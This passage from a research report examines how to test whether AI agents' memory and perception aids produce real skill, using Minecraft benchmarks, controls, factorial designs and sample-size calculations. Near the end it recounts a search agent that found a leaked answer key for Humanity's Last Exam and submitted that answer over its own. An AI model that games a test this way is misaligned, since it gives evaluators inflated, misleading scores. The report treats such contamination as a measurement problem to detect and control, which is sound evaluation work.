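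The Gemini 4 Argon team had access much like L when it defeated the Ender Dragon. Kimi never reached the Nether under G, which suggests that such access can matter a great deal for getting there. But the Gemini agents were lucky with their terrain. Faldor and colleagues report that one of them found 55 blocks of lava in a village before the team built its portal. Lava in a village is usually in the open, so the team may not have needed to see through rock to get its obsidian.

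## Tests that tell a learned skill from a replayed solution

Yi and colleagues measured the value of hidden facts by changing one setting and running the same agent again. Researchers can switch a memory module off in the same way to measure how much memory helps on the tested tasks. But the change in score doesn't show whether an agent that does better after practice has learned something it can use on new tasks or is repeating a solution it saved.

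### Other causes of a higher score

The table lists the main explanations other than a transferable skill, with a way to rule out each.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| A copied solution | Test on a task whose solution the agent has never saved |
| Tools left in the inventory | Empty the inventory before the test |
| A changed world, such as a tunnel already dug | Rebuild the world before the test |
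| A longer prompt | Add irrelevant text to the prompt instead of memories |
| More computation | Give every agent the same budget in practice and in the test |
| Practice of any kind | Compare with practice on unrelated tasks |
| Luck | Repeat the runs |

*Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) reports a test for copying. Its simulated agents learned to predict changes along their routes, but the experimenters withheld one transition from all training. Agents that remembered whole episodes or particular positions had nothing to replay, so their accuracy on that transition stayed near 0.566, about the same as an agent without usable history. Agents that pooled what they had learned in different places reached 0.898, where the best possible accuracy was 0.90, so they must have learned a general relation.

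A memory could change an agent's score simply by making the prompt longer. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests this on 111 programming tasks from real code repositories. Five models attempted each task without a memory and with a lesson from earlier work on the same repository. Three of them also attempted it with a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software. The lessons raised the success rates of four models by 1.1 to 4.5 points and left the fifth unchanged, while the irrelevant passage lowered the rates of the three models that received it by 0.7 to 3.4 points. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, but chance might, since every model's 95% interval includes zero. The experimenters also kept only tasks on which a lesson had already helped another model, so the gains would probably be smaller on a random set of tasks.

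More surprisingly, the irrelevant passage made the agent faster. The model glm-5 averaged 77.1 steps per task without a memory, 66.2 with a lesson, and 69.3 with the irrelevant passage. More than two thirds of the saving therefore appeared without any useful content. Without this control, the whole saving would have looked like a benefit of memory.

### How MC-EvoBench works

Song and colleagues built MC-EvoBench to apply several of these controls in Minecraft. Their transfer test uses an extended version of the agent JARVIS-1. A language model writes up to six short instructions for each stage of a task, and a learned controller carries them out using the screen image. After each stage of practice, the language model writes one sentence of advice, which the harness saves with the instruction, plan and outcome. When a new stage begins, the harness retrieves up to four records, ranked by how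 many words their instructions share with the current one, with a small bonus for past successes.

The test has four steps:

1. In the source run, the agent practises for a fixed number of game steps. If an attempt ends early, the harness restarts it until the agent has used them all.
2. The harness freezes the memory, so the agent can read it during the test but can't add to it.
3. The harness resets the world and empties the inventory. Only the memory carries over.
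4. In the target run, the agent attempts a new chain of stages. It has at most 450 steps for each stage, and the run stops at the first one it fails.

Song and colleagues repeat this for three families of tasks. In the stone-tool family, the target is a stone shovel. To craft it, the agent has to collect a log, make planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, and then mine cobblestone in two stages. The four conditions differ only in what the agent did beforehand.

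| Condition | Practice before the stone shovel |
|---|---|
| No prior | None |
| Related | The same first seven stages, then a stone pickaxe |
| Unrelated | Collecting cactus, sugar cane, pumpkin, melon, two kinds of mushroom, gravel and clay |
| Shuffled | The related stages in reverse order, starting with the stone pickaxe |

The unrelated condition measures the effect of practice regardless of its content, and Song and colleagues intend the shuffled condition to test whether the order matters. Each condition has five runs, each with a different seed for the agent's random choices.

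The world seed is the same in practice and in the test. A reset removes the agent's tunnels but not the terrain, so advice such as "the trees are to the left" would still be correct. Voyager avoided this by testing in a newly generated world.

The main measure is the stage success rate, the share of planned stages that the agent passes. For a chain of K stages,

M = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K,

where vᵢ is 1 if the agent passes stage i and 0 otherwise. Stages that it never reaches count as failures. If M_R, M_U and M_S are the average rates after related, unrelated and shuffled practice, the benefit specific to related practice is

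M_R − (M_U + M_S)/2.

### Practice that lowered the score

The table gives the stage success rates and this contrast, with its 95% interval in brackets.

| Target | Stages | No prior | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia planks | 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.050 (−0.723 to 0.823) |
| Wooden shovel | 5 | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.000 (−0.152 to 0.152) |
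| Stone shovel | 8 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.000 (−0.095 to 0.095) |

For the stone shovel, each condition had 40 stages (five runs of eight). The agents passed six without practice, two after related practice, one after unrelated practice and three after shuffled practice. The contrast, which is the pass rate after related practice minus the mean of the rates after unrelated and shuffled practice, is 0.050 − (0.025 + 0.075)/2 = 0.

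The contrast was zero even though the score after related practice was only a third of the score without any practice (the no-prior score). The contrast doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out the no-prior score. It could even be positive for an agent that practice had harmed, if unrelated practice harmed it more. Song and colleagues therefore claim a benefit only when related practice beats both the controls and no practice.

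The drop could be due to chance, since its 95% interval, calculated from the five pairs of runs, goes from about −0.23 to 0.03. If it is real, the most likely cause is that the agents' memories consisted mostly of failures. During related practice for the stone shovel, the five agents passed 21 stages and ran out of steps on 41. *After the Fix* (2026) shows that a record of failure can hurt performance. In one of its settings, agents completed 42 of 100 tasks with no experience, 23 with the full record of an uncorrected attempt at an earlier task, and 67 when that record included a correction. In its other setting, however, corrections brought no general gain, so the record of failures is only a plausible explanation of the Minecraft result.

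The only positive contrast in stage success is 0.050, for acacia planks, where the agents had practised with birch. It falls to −0.19 without one seed, in which the agent passed both stages after related practice and neither after the other two kinds.

The shuffled condition is also a weaker control than its name suggests. In the stone-tool family, it begins with crafting a stone pickaxe from an empty inventory, which is impossible in the time allowed, and each attempt stops at the first failure. The run records list 40 timeouts and no passed stages, or eight failed attempts at the pickaxe for each of the five agents. The agents never practised the other stages. The comparison therefore tests the effect of repeated failure on a relevant task, and whether order matters remains unknown.

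### Limits of the null result

No target run for the stone shovel passed more than two of the eight stages. The agents collected a log and sometimes made planks, but never made sticks. Anything they might have remembered about mining stone or crafting a pickaxe therefore could not have affected the score.

Song and colleagues found the same bottleneck in separate runs that tested agents without any transfer. Three agents with a learned controller and no planner attempted to collect a log 126 times in total. They succeeded 70 times, went on to make planks 41 times and sticks four times, and never made a crafting table. Adding a GPT planner to JARVIS-1 made it worse. Its average stage success fell from 7.5% to 1.5%, the same as for an agent that does nothing. (Doing nothing can score above zero because some stages pass at once, for example if coal is already in view.)

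The agents also had little time. At Minecraft's normal speed of 20 steps per second, 450 steps take 22.5 seconds, and the 3,600 practice steps for the stone shovel take three minutes.

The result shows that an agent can accumulate experience without getting better, and that a full memory is not evidence of learning. It can't show that memory is useless to Minecraft agents, or even to this one if it had a better controller and longer practice. With only five runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

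The amount of computation also differed. Song and colleagues matched the number of game steps, but the language model made an average of 24.8 calls during related practice for the stone shovel, compared with 16.4 during unrelated practice and 16.0 during shuffled practice. The extra calls would have made a positive result harder to interpret, but they can't explain why related practice failed to help.

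A positive result would have been even harder to interpret, because seven of the eight stages for the stone shovel are identical to stages in the related practice. An agent could have scored 7/8 by repeating saved plans, so h in the mixture formula from the section on stored solutions could be as high as 0.875. The contrast can distinguish relevant memories from irrelevant ones, but not a skill from a copied solution when the source and target overlap this much. The acacia task is a better test of skill because the agent has to adapt what it learned about birch. For the tools, researchers could supply the materials and score only the shovel.

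### Agents that did gain from experience

In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) found clear gains when personal assistants, agents that manage a user's files, messages and routines, could use what they had saved from earlier sessions. The benchmark has 204 episodes in 26 scenarios. In a typical scenario, the agent learns a preference, rule or procedure in one episode and needs it in a later one, where nobody repeats it. Each episode starts a new session with an empty prompt history, so the information can carry over only through the agent's saved state. The researchers run the later episode with and without access to that state, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and seed the same.

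The table gives the scores of GPT-5.4 in an agent framework called Hermes, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over three runs.

| What the agent needs to do | Without saved state | With saved state | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a fact or preference | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Repeat a procedure | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Look up a stored reference at the right time | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Replace outdated information | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
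| Overall | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

All seven models gained 0.13 to 0.24 overall. Xue and colleagues included control episodes in which the earlier information was missing, outdated, or similar to what the agent needed but irrelevant. They count a gain as evidence of learning only if it exceeds what these controls can explain. But the figures in the table compare results with and without memory, so they are not equivalent to the contrast in MC-EvoBench.

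The language model probably explains little of the difference between the two results, since Song and colleagues list GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.6-sol as planners for their agent. GPT-5.4 can already edit a file or send a message, and needs only the right rule to follow. The Minecraft agent often couldn't collect a log, whatever information its planner had. The software around the model matters in PAST-Bench too. With MiniMax-M2.7, saved state raised the score by 0.13 in the Hermes framework but lowered it by 0.08 in another, Agent-Zero.

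PAST-Bench is good evidence that memory can improve an agent under controlled conditions, but most of the improvement comes from retained facts. Even the gain on procedures comes from repeating a workflow the agent saved earlier. This is useful in an office assistant, but it is close to what this report calls a stored solution.

In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for a general skill. They took tasks in web research, algorithms, software engineering and office work, and identified the procedures that successful attempts had in common. They divided the tasks into 528 for practice and 267 for testing. No task appears in both sets, so an agent can't resubmit an old answer. But every test task shares at least one procedure with a practice task, so the agent can reuse a method it has learned, such as a way of debugging.

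Written skills extracted from the practice tasks improved the average score in all 24 combinations of model, agent framework and subject. The average gains for the three models were 5.8, 7.5 and 10.5 points. The skills came from attempts by other models, so their content evidently carries over from one model to another. But the agents had help choosing them, because the researchers had labelled each test task with the relevant group of skills and the harness used that label to retrieve them.

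Methods without this help were less reliable, and each of the three lowered the score in at least one combination. Memento, which retrieves the most similar past case, lowered one agent's score by 36.3 points in software engineering. GEPA did better, raising all three models' average scores by 1.2 to 5.7 points. It uses the practice tasks to improve a single prompt, which the agent then gets for every test task, so replay seems unlikely to explain those gains. However, Gao and colleagues didn't test skills from unrelated tasks, so some of the benefit may come from having more detailed instructions of any kind.

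An agent can also gain speed without getting better final results, as Voyager did. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of related machine-learning problems, most with a 30-minute limit. The agents either kept their session and files from one problem to the next or started afresh each time. The problems differed enough that an old solution would not work unchanged. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents that kept their files led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2, and only two of the five were still ahead.

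Part of the early lead comes from a faster start. An agent scores zero until it submits something valid, and Kimi K3 did so 9.2 minutes sooner when it had kept its files. The researchers also gave agents written insights from earlier problems, either matched to the new problem or shuffled. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and searched, but didn't consistently improve their final results. The measured benefit of experience therefore depends on when the agents are scored, since it was large early on and almost absent from the final scores.

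### Tasks that depend on a private document

All of these tests leave some doubt about what the agent knew beforehand, because its model may have learned a procedure in training. One remedy is to base the task on rules that exist nowhere else. Tian, Li and colleagues call such tasks knowledge-gated in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026).

Each task comes with a document, a few kilobytes long, describing the conventions of an invented workplace. In one task, the agent calculates a product's cost from its parts, and the document specifies a 12% overhead that compounds at each level of assembly, a price of 0.00 for any part without a listed price, and a value of −1.00 if the parts list refers back to itself. A competent accountant could choose other rules, but the automatic grader accepts only these. The agent receives exactly the same instruction with and without the document. The instruction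 refers to "the established in-house specification" and tells the agent to use common conventions if there is none, so an agent without the document still produces an answer.

Tian and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 five times on each of 15 tasks. It passed 51 of 75 attempts with the document and none of 75 without it. A useful document has a smaller effect in ordinary tests. For example, a workflow manual raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 34.2% to 51.8% on a set of customer-service tasks for a phone company. GPT-4.1 could already do many of those tasks without the manual, whereas success on Tian and colleagues' tasks was practically impossible without the rules in the document.

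The researchers also tested a false document on the parts-costing task. It had nearly the same length and layout as the correct one but changed all three rules, including the overhead rate, which it gave as 15%. Opus passed all five attempts with the correct document and none with the false one. This is a stricter control than irrelevant text, and it rules out the explanation that any official-looking document helps, though the researchers ran it on only one task.

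A low score with the document is harder to interpret. Alibaba's model Qwen3.6-Plus, running in a different harness, passed 17 of 75 attempts, including none of five on parts costing and none of five on assessing contract clauses. Tian and colleagues then put the document and the data for these two tasks directly into conversations without files or tools, using a smaller set of contracts for the second task. Qwen repeated the rules correctly and got the right answer in all 20 conversations. It could evidently follow the rules, so its failures in the full test probably came from problems with finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

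The design includes automatic checks for leaked rules on only nine of the 15 tasks. On three tasks Opus failed every attempt even with the document, so those tasks can't show whether the document matters. A pass also doesn't show that the agent learned a skill, since it may only have applied rules it could read during the run. The same kind of task could test memory if the agent read the document in a source run but didn't have it in the target run. A pass could then come only from what the agent had saved.

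### Random tokens in software tasks

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) uses almost exactly this design for coding agents. Each test has three sessions in the same repository. In the first two, the agent encounters information such as a reviewer's rule that new code must include a particular marker. The marker is a random string, so the model can't have learned it in training and can't work it out from the code. In the third session, the agent must write new code without the marker appearing in the prompt or in any file available to it. The automatic test passes only if the agent reproduces the marker exactly.

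Singh ran 60 of these tests three times each with GPT-5.5, for a total of 180 attempts per memory system. The agent passed 21 attempts (12%) without a memory and 89 (49%) with a simple one that stored the earlier information word for word. The 95% intervals, 5% to 20% and 38% to 62%, don't overlap. With a more elaborate system that combined the exact text with sorted and checked notes, the agent passed 95, which is not a statistically significant improvement.

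Five other memory systems, including one that retrieved past sessions and one that saved summaries, passed only 19 to 21 attempts, no more than the agent without a memory. They presumably lost the exact string or failed to retrieve it, since a summary can keep the point of a rule but omit the marker. Such a system might still do well on a test of general lessons, so these scores aren't a general ranking of memory systems.

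If memory were the only source of the answers, the agent without memory would have passed nothing, so its 21 passes are a useful check on the design. Singh flags two of the ten test categories because they left too little room for memory to make a difference. Judged by passes without memory, the answers in the private documents were better hidden, with no passes in 75 attempts.

Many of the failures with a memory may be ordinary coding errors. The agent couldn't run the repository's Python tests, and without a memory it passed only 79.7% of the time even in the two preparatory sessions, just under Singh's minimum of 80%. A pass requires both the right marker and working code, so the 49% understates how often the memory supplied the marker.

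Singh discarded the results of a first run because the agents could read files outside their working folders, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. For the results above, each agent ran in a container without those files. Singh confirmed that the agent couldn't open a file planted outside the container, but left the network connection open because the model runs on a remote server.

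## Switching memory and perception aids on and off together

Yi and colleagues switched hidden facts on and off, and Song and colleagues did the same with memory. Neither team varied both, and MP5-core lost its memory, coordinates, language model and controller all at once. This leaves a gap, because the usefulness of one can depend on the other. A saved plan that ends with "mine the diamond" is of little use to an agent that can't find a diamond. Researchers can't detect this dependence with the usual form of ablation, which removes only one component at a time from a complete agent.

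### Four cells instead of two

The remedy is to test every combination. Two components that can each be on or off have four combinations, which form a 2 × 2 factorial design. The success rates below are invented examples for an agent that has to obtain a diamond.

| | No privileged information | Privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Memory | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Memory adds 0.10 if the agent has to find its own ore, and 0.35 if a tool finds the ore for it. The difference between these two gains is the interaction:

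both − memory alone − information alone + neither = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.25.

An interaction of zero would mean that memory adds the same amount either way.

Two researchers could correctly measure very different effects of memory and privileged information in this agent, depending on whether they start with the full agent or the bare one. The full agent scores 0.60 higher than the bare one. Removing only memory from the full agent lowers the score by 0.35, and removing only privileged information lowers it by 0.50. These losses add up to 0.85 because both include the interaction between the two aids. Adding only memory to the bare agent raises the score by 0.10, and adding only privileged information raises it by 0.25. These gains add up to 0.35 because neither includes the interaction.

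One way to divide the 0.60 is to average over the two orders in which someone could add the components:

- memory: (0.10 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.225
- privileged information: (0.25 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.375

This average is the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among its contributors. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) calculates it for four parts of an agent (planning, reasoning, action and reflection) from all 16 combinations. The Shapley value is a useful summary, but it doesn't show the interaction, because memory would also get 0.225 if it added that same amount with or without privileged information.

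The example would show some interaction even if the two components did unrelated jobs, because the agent has to both plan correctly and find the ore, so the chances of success multiply. Memory alone multiplies the bare agent's success rate by 1.5, and privileged information alone multiplies it by 2.25. Together they would give 0.20 × 1.5 × 2.25 = 0.675, which is an interaction of 0.125. The other half of the 0.25 interaction needs another explanation, such as saved programs that call the search tool by name.

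Components can also substitute for each other. In a world the agent has visited before, a saved list of coordinates and a tool that looks them up give it the same information. The success rate might be 0.20 with neither and 0.70 with either one or both. Removing only one from the full agent would then change nothing, and a reader would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The interaction here is −0.50.

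As an earlier section suggested, queries and tools may be substitutes of this kind in Yi and colleagues' experiment. Their software can apply a separate rule to each of the three read sites, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, but their main results cover only three. Testing the other five would settle the question.

### Keeping the cells comparable

The comparison works only if the model, the worlds and the budget are the same in all four cells. The budget should cover calls to the language model as well as game time. With privileged information off, the agent should still be able to use its tools to walk and dig, but the tools should select only targets the agent has seen. In the cells without memory, irrelevant text can fill the space that memory would occupy in the prompt, as in the previous section's control.

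The experimenter also has to decide what access the agent has while it builds its memory. An agent that practises with open tools may save a program that simply calls mineBlock for diamond ore, which is nearly useless once the tool can't detect ore through rock. An agent that practises under the stricter rule may save a tunnelling routine that works in both conditions. If the experimenter tested only the first memory, stored solutions would look worthless without privileged information, even though a different memory might have helped. Building one memory under each rule and testing both would avoid this, but would add two more cells to the experiment.

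### Four cells in simpler games

Qin and colleagues' ablation of MP5 already tests all four combinations of two factors, but both factors are memories. At the Stone level, saved plans added 8.7 points when the agent also had its reference material and 3.3 points when it didn't. The interaction is 5.3 points with a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance.

The closest data on memory and perception come from simpler games. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests 13 language models in six video games, with memory and perception modules that researchers can turn on and off. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, report all four cells for six models in four of these games:

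- Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets;
- 2048, in which the player merges numbered tiles;
- Tetris;
- Candy Crush, in which the player swaps sweets to line up matching ones.

*LMGAME-BENCH* reports the four cells only for Sokoban and 2048. Its scores for those games are identical to the other paper's, so the two papers provide only one set of data.

In these four games, the perception module can read the board from the game's internal state and give the model a table with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". In the other two games, Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, OpenAI's model o3 describes the screen in words. Zhang and colleagues also built a mode that works from the screen image and one that combines image and table. *LMGAME-BENCH* doesn't state which mode produced each score, but it attributes the gains in Sokoban to the internal state.

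Reading a game's internal state doesn't always give a model privileged information in this report's sense. The whole Sokoban board is on the screen, so the perception module's table contains nothing that a player couldn't see. It removes mistakes in reading the picture, much as the exact block labels do in the Minecraft experiments.

The memory module holds the last few positions and moves of the current game, with a short written reflection on the latest move, so it also differs from a store of old solutions. According to *LMGAME-BENCH*, o3 wrote these reflections. If it did so for every model, the weaker models were getting advice from a stronger one, and part of their gain from memory is due to o3.

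The table gives average scores for three of the six models. The last column applies the interaction formula to them.

| Game | Model | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Sokoban | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Sokoban | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048 | o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 | −13.9 |
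| 2048 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 | 5.1 |
| 2048 | GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 | −3.2 |
| Tetris | o4-mini | 15.0 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 25.3 | −12.4 |
| Tetris | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 16.3 | −6.4 |
| Tetris | GPT-4o | 14.7 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | −3.3 |
| Candy Crush | o4-mini | 110.7 | 202.3 | 32.0 | 487.3 | 363.7 |
| Candy Crush | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126.3 | 187.3 | 270.3 | 484.0 | 152.7 |
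| Candy Crush | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 49.3 | 78.3 | 147.3 | 78.7 |

Sokoban scores count boxes on targets, and Candy Crush scores count sweets cleared in 50 moves. The 2048 score is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 points means a doubling. In this comparison, Zhang and colleagues report a Tetris score of 106.7 for GPT-4o with both modules, the same as its 2048 score. This is almost certainly a misprint, since their main results give 14.0.

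The Candy Crush results look most like the invented example. For o4-mini, the perception module alone lowers the score from 110.7 to 32.0, but it adds 285 points when the model also has memory. A researcher who tested the modules one at a time would have discarded the perception module. In Tetris, o4-mini does best with perception alone, and adding memory lowers its score from 38.0 to 25.3.

In 2048, memory and the perception module have nearly additive effects on GPT-4o's score. Memory adds 36.6 points without the perception module and 33.4 with it, and each gain corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase in the tiles merged. But the model scored far below the random-play average of 100.4 without memory and only slightly above it with memory. A run ends after ten consecutive turns that leave the board unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues note that weaker models kept repeating invalid moves.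 Memory probably helped mostly by stopping the model from repeating such moves.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two modules together bring "additive or even multiplicative improvements" in all four games. Their scores don't support this as a general rule. Using both modules gives the highest of the four scores in 11 of the 24 model-game pairs, and in three of the other pairs the model scores zero in all four settings.

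The bigger problem is noise, because each cell averages only three runs. Claude 3.7's Candy Crush score with perception alone has a standard deviation of 240, and the standard error of its memory–perception interaction is about 172, which is larger than the interaction itself. Averaged over all six models, the Candy Crush interaction is 105 points, with a 95% interval of about −54 to 263, so even the clearest pattern in the data could be due to chance.

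There is better evidence that the two modules help when used together. *LMGAME-BENCH* compares each of ten models with and without the full harness, using a paired t-test for each game.

| Game | Average gain | p |
|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush | 217.5 | 0.002 |
| Sokoban | 1.97 | 0.014 |
| 2048 | 17.8 | 0.042 |
| Ace Attorney | 3.2 | 0.043 |
| Tetris | 5.6 | 0.049 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 289.1 | 0.181 |

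Only the Candy Crush p-value stays below 0.05 after Holm's correction for six tests. The tests also use only two of the four cells, so they can't show which module caused the difference.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their scores are a poor guide to how well current models play. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* tests two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in Minecraft, but removes only one part of the memory at a time. Without stored images, for example, the models reached 8.0 and 8.7 of the ten milestones on the way to a diamond. All four removals lowered scores, which is some evidence that each part contributes. But removing parts one at a time can't show whether stored images would help an agent as much if it had no saved procedures.

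### All 32 combinations of five components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran a much larger factorial experiment on question answering, testing all 32 on/off combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The questions came from HotpotQA and usually require combining facts from several articles. "Tools" means a search function, and "memory" means an instruction to keep notes while working. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of the answer match the correct one.

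For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, four of the 32 combinations form a 2 × 2 design for memory and tools:

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.047 | 0.284 |
| Memory | 0.075 | 0.180 |

On a single random seed, memory seemed to help slightly without tools and do serious harm with them, for an interaction of −0.132. Most of the apparent harm disappeared when Liu repeated the two combinations with tools over ten seeds. They averaged 0.233 without memory and 0.227 with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.68).

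Liu's data also give a reason not to worry about interactions. A formula that gives each component the same value whatever else is present explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. It also predicts left-out combinations better than a formula with an extra term for every pair of components. If this were true of agents in general, researchers could safely measure one component at a time.

However, much of the good fit comes from the effect of tools. Every combination with tools beat every combination without them, partly because the agents needed a tool to submit an answer. A formula that captured little besides this effect would fit well but could still be wrong about the smaller ones. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when Liu added it to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. None of the largest reversals is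 statistically significant by itself, so the data don't show whether they are real.

Each further component doubles the number of combinations to test, which is probably why full factorial tests are rare. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) studies an agent that translates mathematics into the language of the proof checker Lean. It keeps the number of combinations to eight by grouping the agent's tools into three kinds: a specialised translation model, error messages from Lean, and search.

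### How many runs it takes

At the Diamond level, MP5 succeeded in 22% of games with its saved plans and about 17% without them. Suppose these were the true rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.1411) / 0.0025 ≈ 980

independent runs per condition. Qin and colleagues had 150.

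Coding agents' scores are just as noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. Scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that when two coding agents using the same model are compared on three runs each, the weaker agent comes out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Detecting the widest gap between two such agents would take about 66 runs of each.

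An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it contains the errors of four cells instead of two. For an interaction I, the formula becomes

n ≈ 7.84 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] / I².

The interaction in the invented example is very large, at 0.25, but would still take about 98 runs per cell to detect, or about 390 in total. With 30 runs per cell, the margin of error would be about ±0.32. An interaction of five points at success rates like MP5's would take nearly 2,000 runs per cell. The same runs can also be used to estimate the average effect of each component, with half the standard error of the interaction estimate.

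Matched worlds, which Yi and colleagues used to cancel out much of the luck with the terrain, can reduce these numbers. With success rates of 22% and 17% and a correlation of 0.5 between the paired results, about 490 pairs would do the work of 980 independent runs per condition. Out of 100 such worlds, the agent would on average:

- fail in both conditions in about 73;
- succeed in both in about 12;
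- succeed only with memory in 10 or 11;
- succeed only without it in 5 or 6.

Only the last two groups, about 16 worlds, provide evidence about whether memory helps. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only these groups. For a 2 × 2 design, the researcher runs all four cells in each world, calculates that world's interaction, and averages the interactions across worlds.

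Matching removes variation due to terrain but not the model's own randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs still differed when the models always chose the most likely next word. If success depends more on the model's choices than on the world, the correlation between matched runs will be low and matching will save few runs.

Repeated runs in one world also cannot replace runs in more worlds. Yi and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling their ten worlds rather than the individual runs. Treating the 50 runs under each rule as independent could have made the results look more certain than they were, because ten worlds contain only ten arrangements of ore.

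### What a report should state

Yi and colleagues ask benchmarks to report the access rule at each read site. Readers need the same detail about memory, because the cost and the origin of a stored solution don't appear in the score. For an agent that may have both, a report should state:

- **Memory contents and origin.** What the memory held when the test began, whether any entry solves a test task, and whether the entries came from the agent's own runs, another model or a person. If the agent practised, the report should also give the access rule during practice.
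- **Source-run cost.** How many attempts, game steps and model calls went into building the memory.
- **Reset rules.** Whether the experimenters reset the world, the inventory and the memory between runs, and whether the agent could add to its memory during the test.
- **Access at each read site.** Which facts could reach the agent through pushed observations, through queries and through tools.
- **Scores in all four cells.** The success rate with neither component, with each one alone and with both, along with the number of worlds, the number of runs in each, and an interval for the interaction.

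## Answers within reach of web and software agents

In Minecraft, stored solutions and hidden facts enter through separate parts of the harness, so an experimenter can switch each one off. On the web and in real codebases, the two often arrive together. Someone has already published a solution to the task, and the agent can find it with the same search engine or command line it needs to do the task legitimately. Emptying the agent's memory doesn't help, because the solution is in the environment. The agent reaches it through permitted actions, so it isn't privileged information in the strict sense. The problem is that the access rules permit too much for what the score is meant to measure.

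### A search agent finds the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. Users need permission to open the official copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Perplexity's search agent, Sonar Deep Research, searched the web for one of these questions and found an unrestricted copy of the exam that another user had uploaded. The copy included both the question and its answer. The agent had also worked out its own answer, which was wrong, but after comparing the two it submitted the one from the dataset.

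Han and colleagues call it search-time contamination when an agent's search returns clues to the answer from the test set itself. They ran three Perplexity agents on HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the test for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions, and 2% to 4% of attempts at GPQA.

On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the others. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, access to Hugging Face added only about 0.5 points to the whole HLE score (0.034 × 15), because the contaminated questions made up about 3.4% of the benchmark.

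The true effect could be larger, because the check flagged a question only if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle". It would have missed a copy of the question on a blog. It would also have wrongly flagged a question if the agent had retrieved an unrelated dataset with a word like "athletes" in its address.

### Three levels of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at what the retrieved pages contained. They distinguish three levels:

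- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or a site that hosts test questions. The agent may not have opened any of them.
- **Question-context leakage.** A retrieved page contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage.** A retrieved page contains both the question and its answer.

They detected the first level by matching addresses against a list of patterns. For the second, they found the longest run of text that the page shared with the question and divided its length by the question's length. For the third, a language model judged whether the page gave the answer away. On one hand-labelled benchmark, this judge found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

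Most of the tests used an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. Explicit answers turned up for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams, but for only 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, seeing an answer raised the accuracy of the agent's current answer from 19% at the moment of the leak to 79% one turn later, though the first figure counts turns without an answer as wrong.

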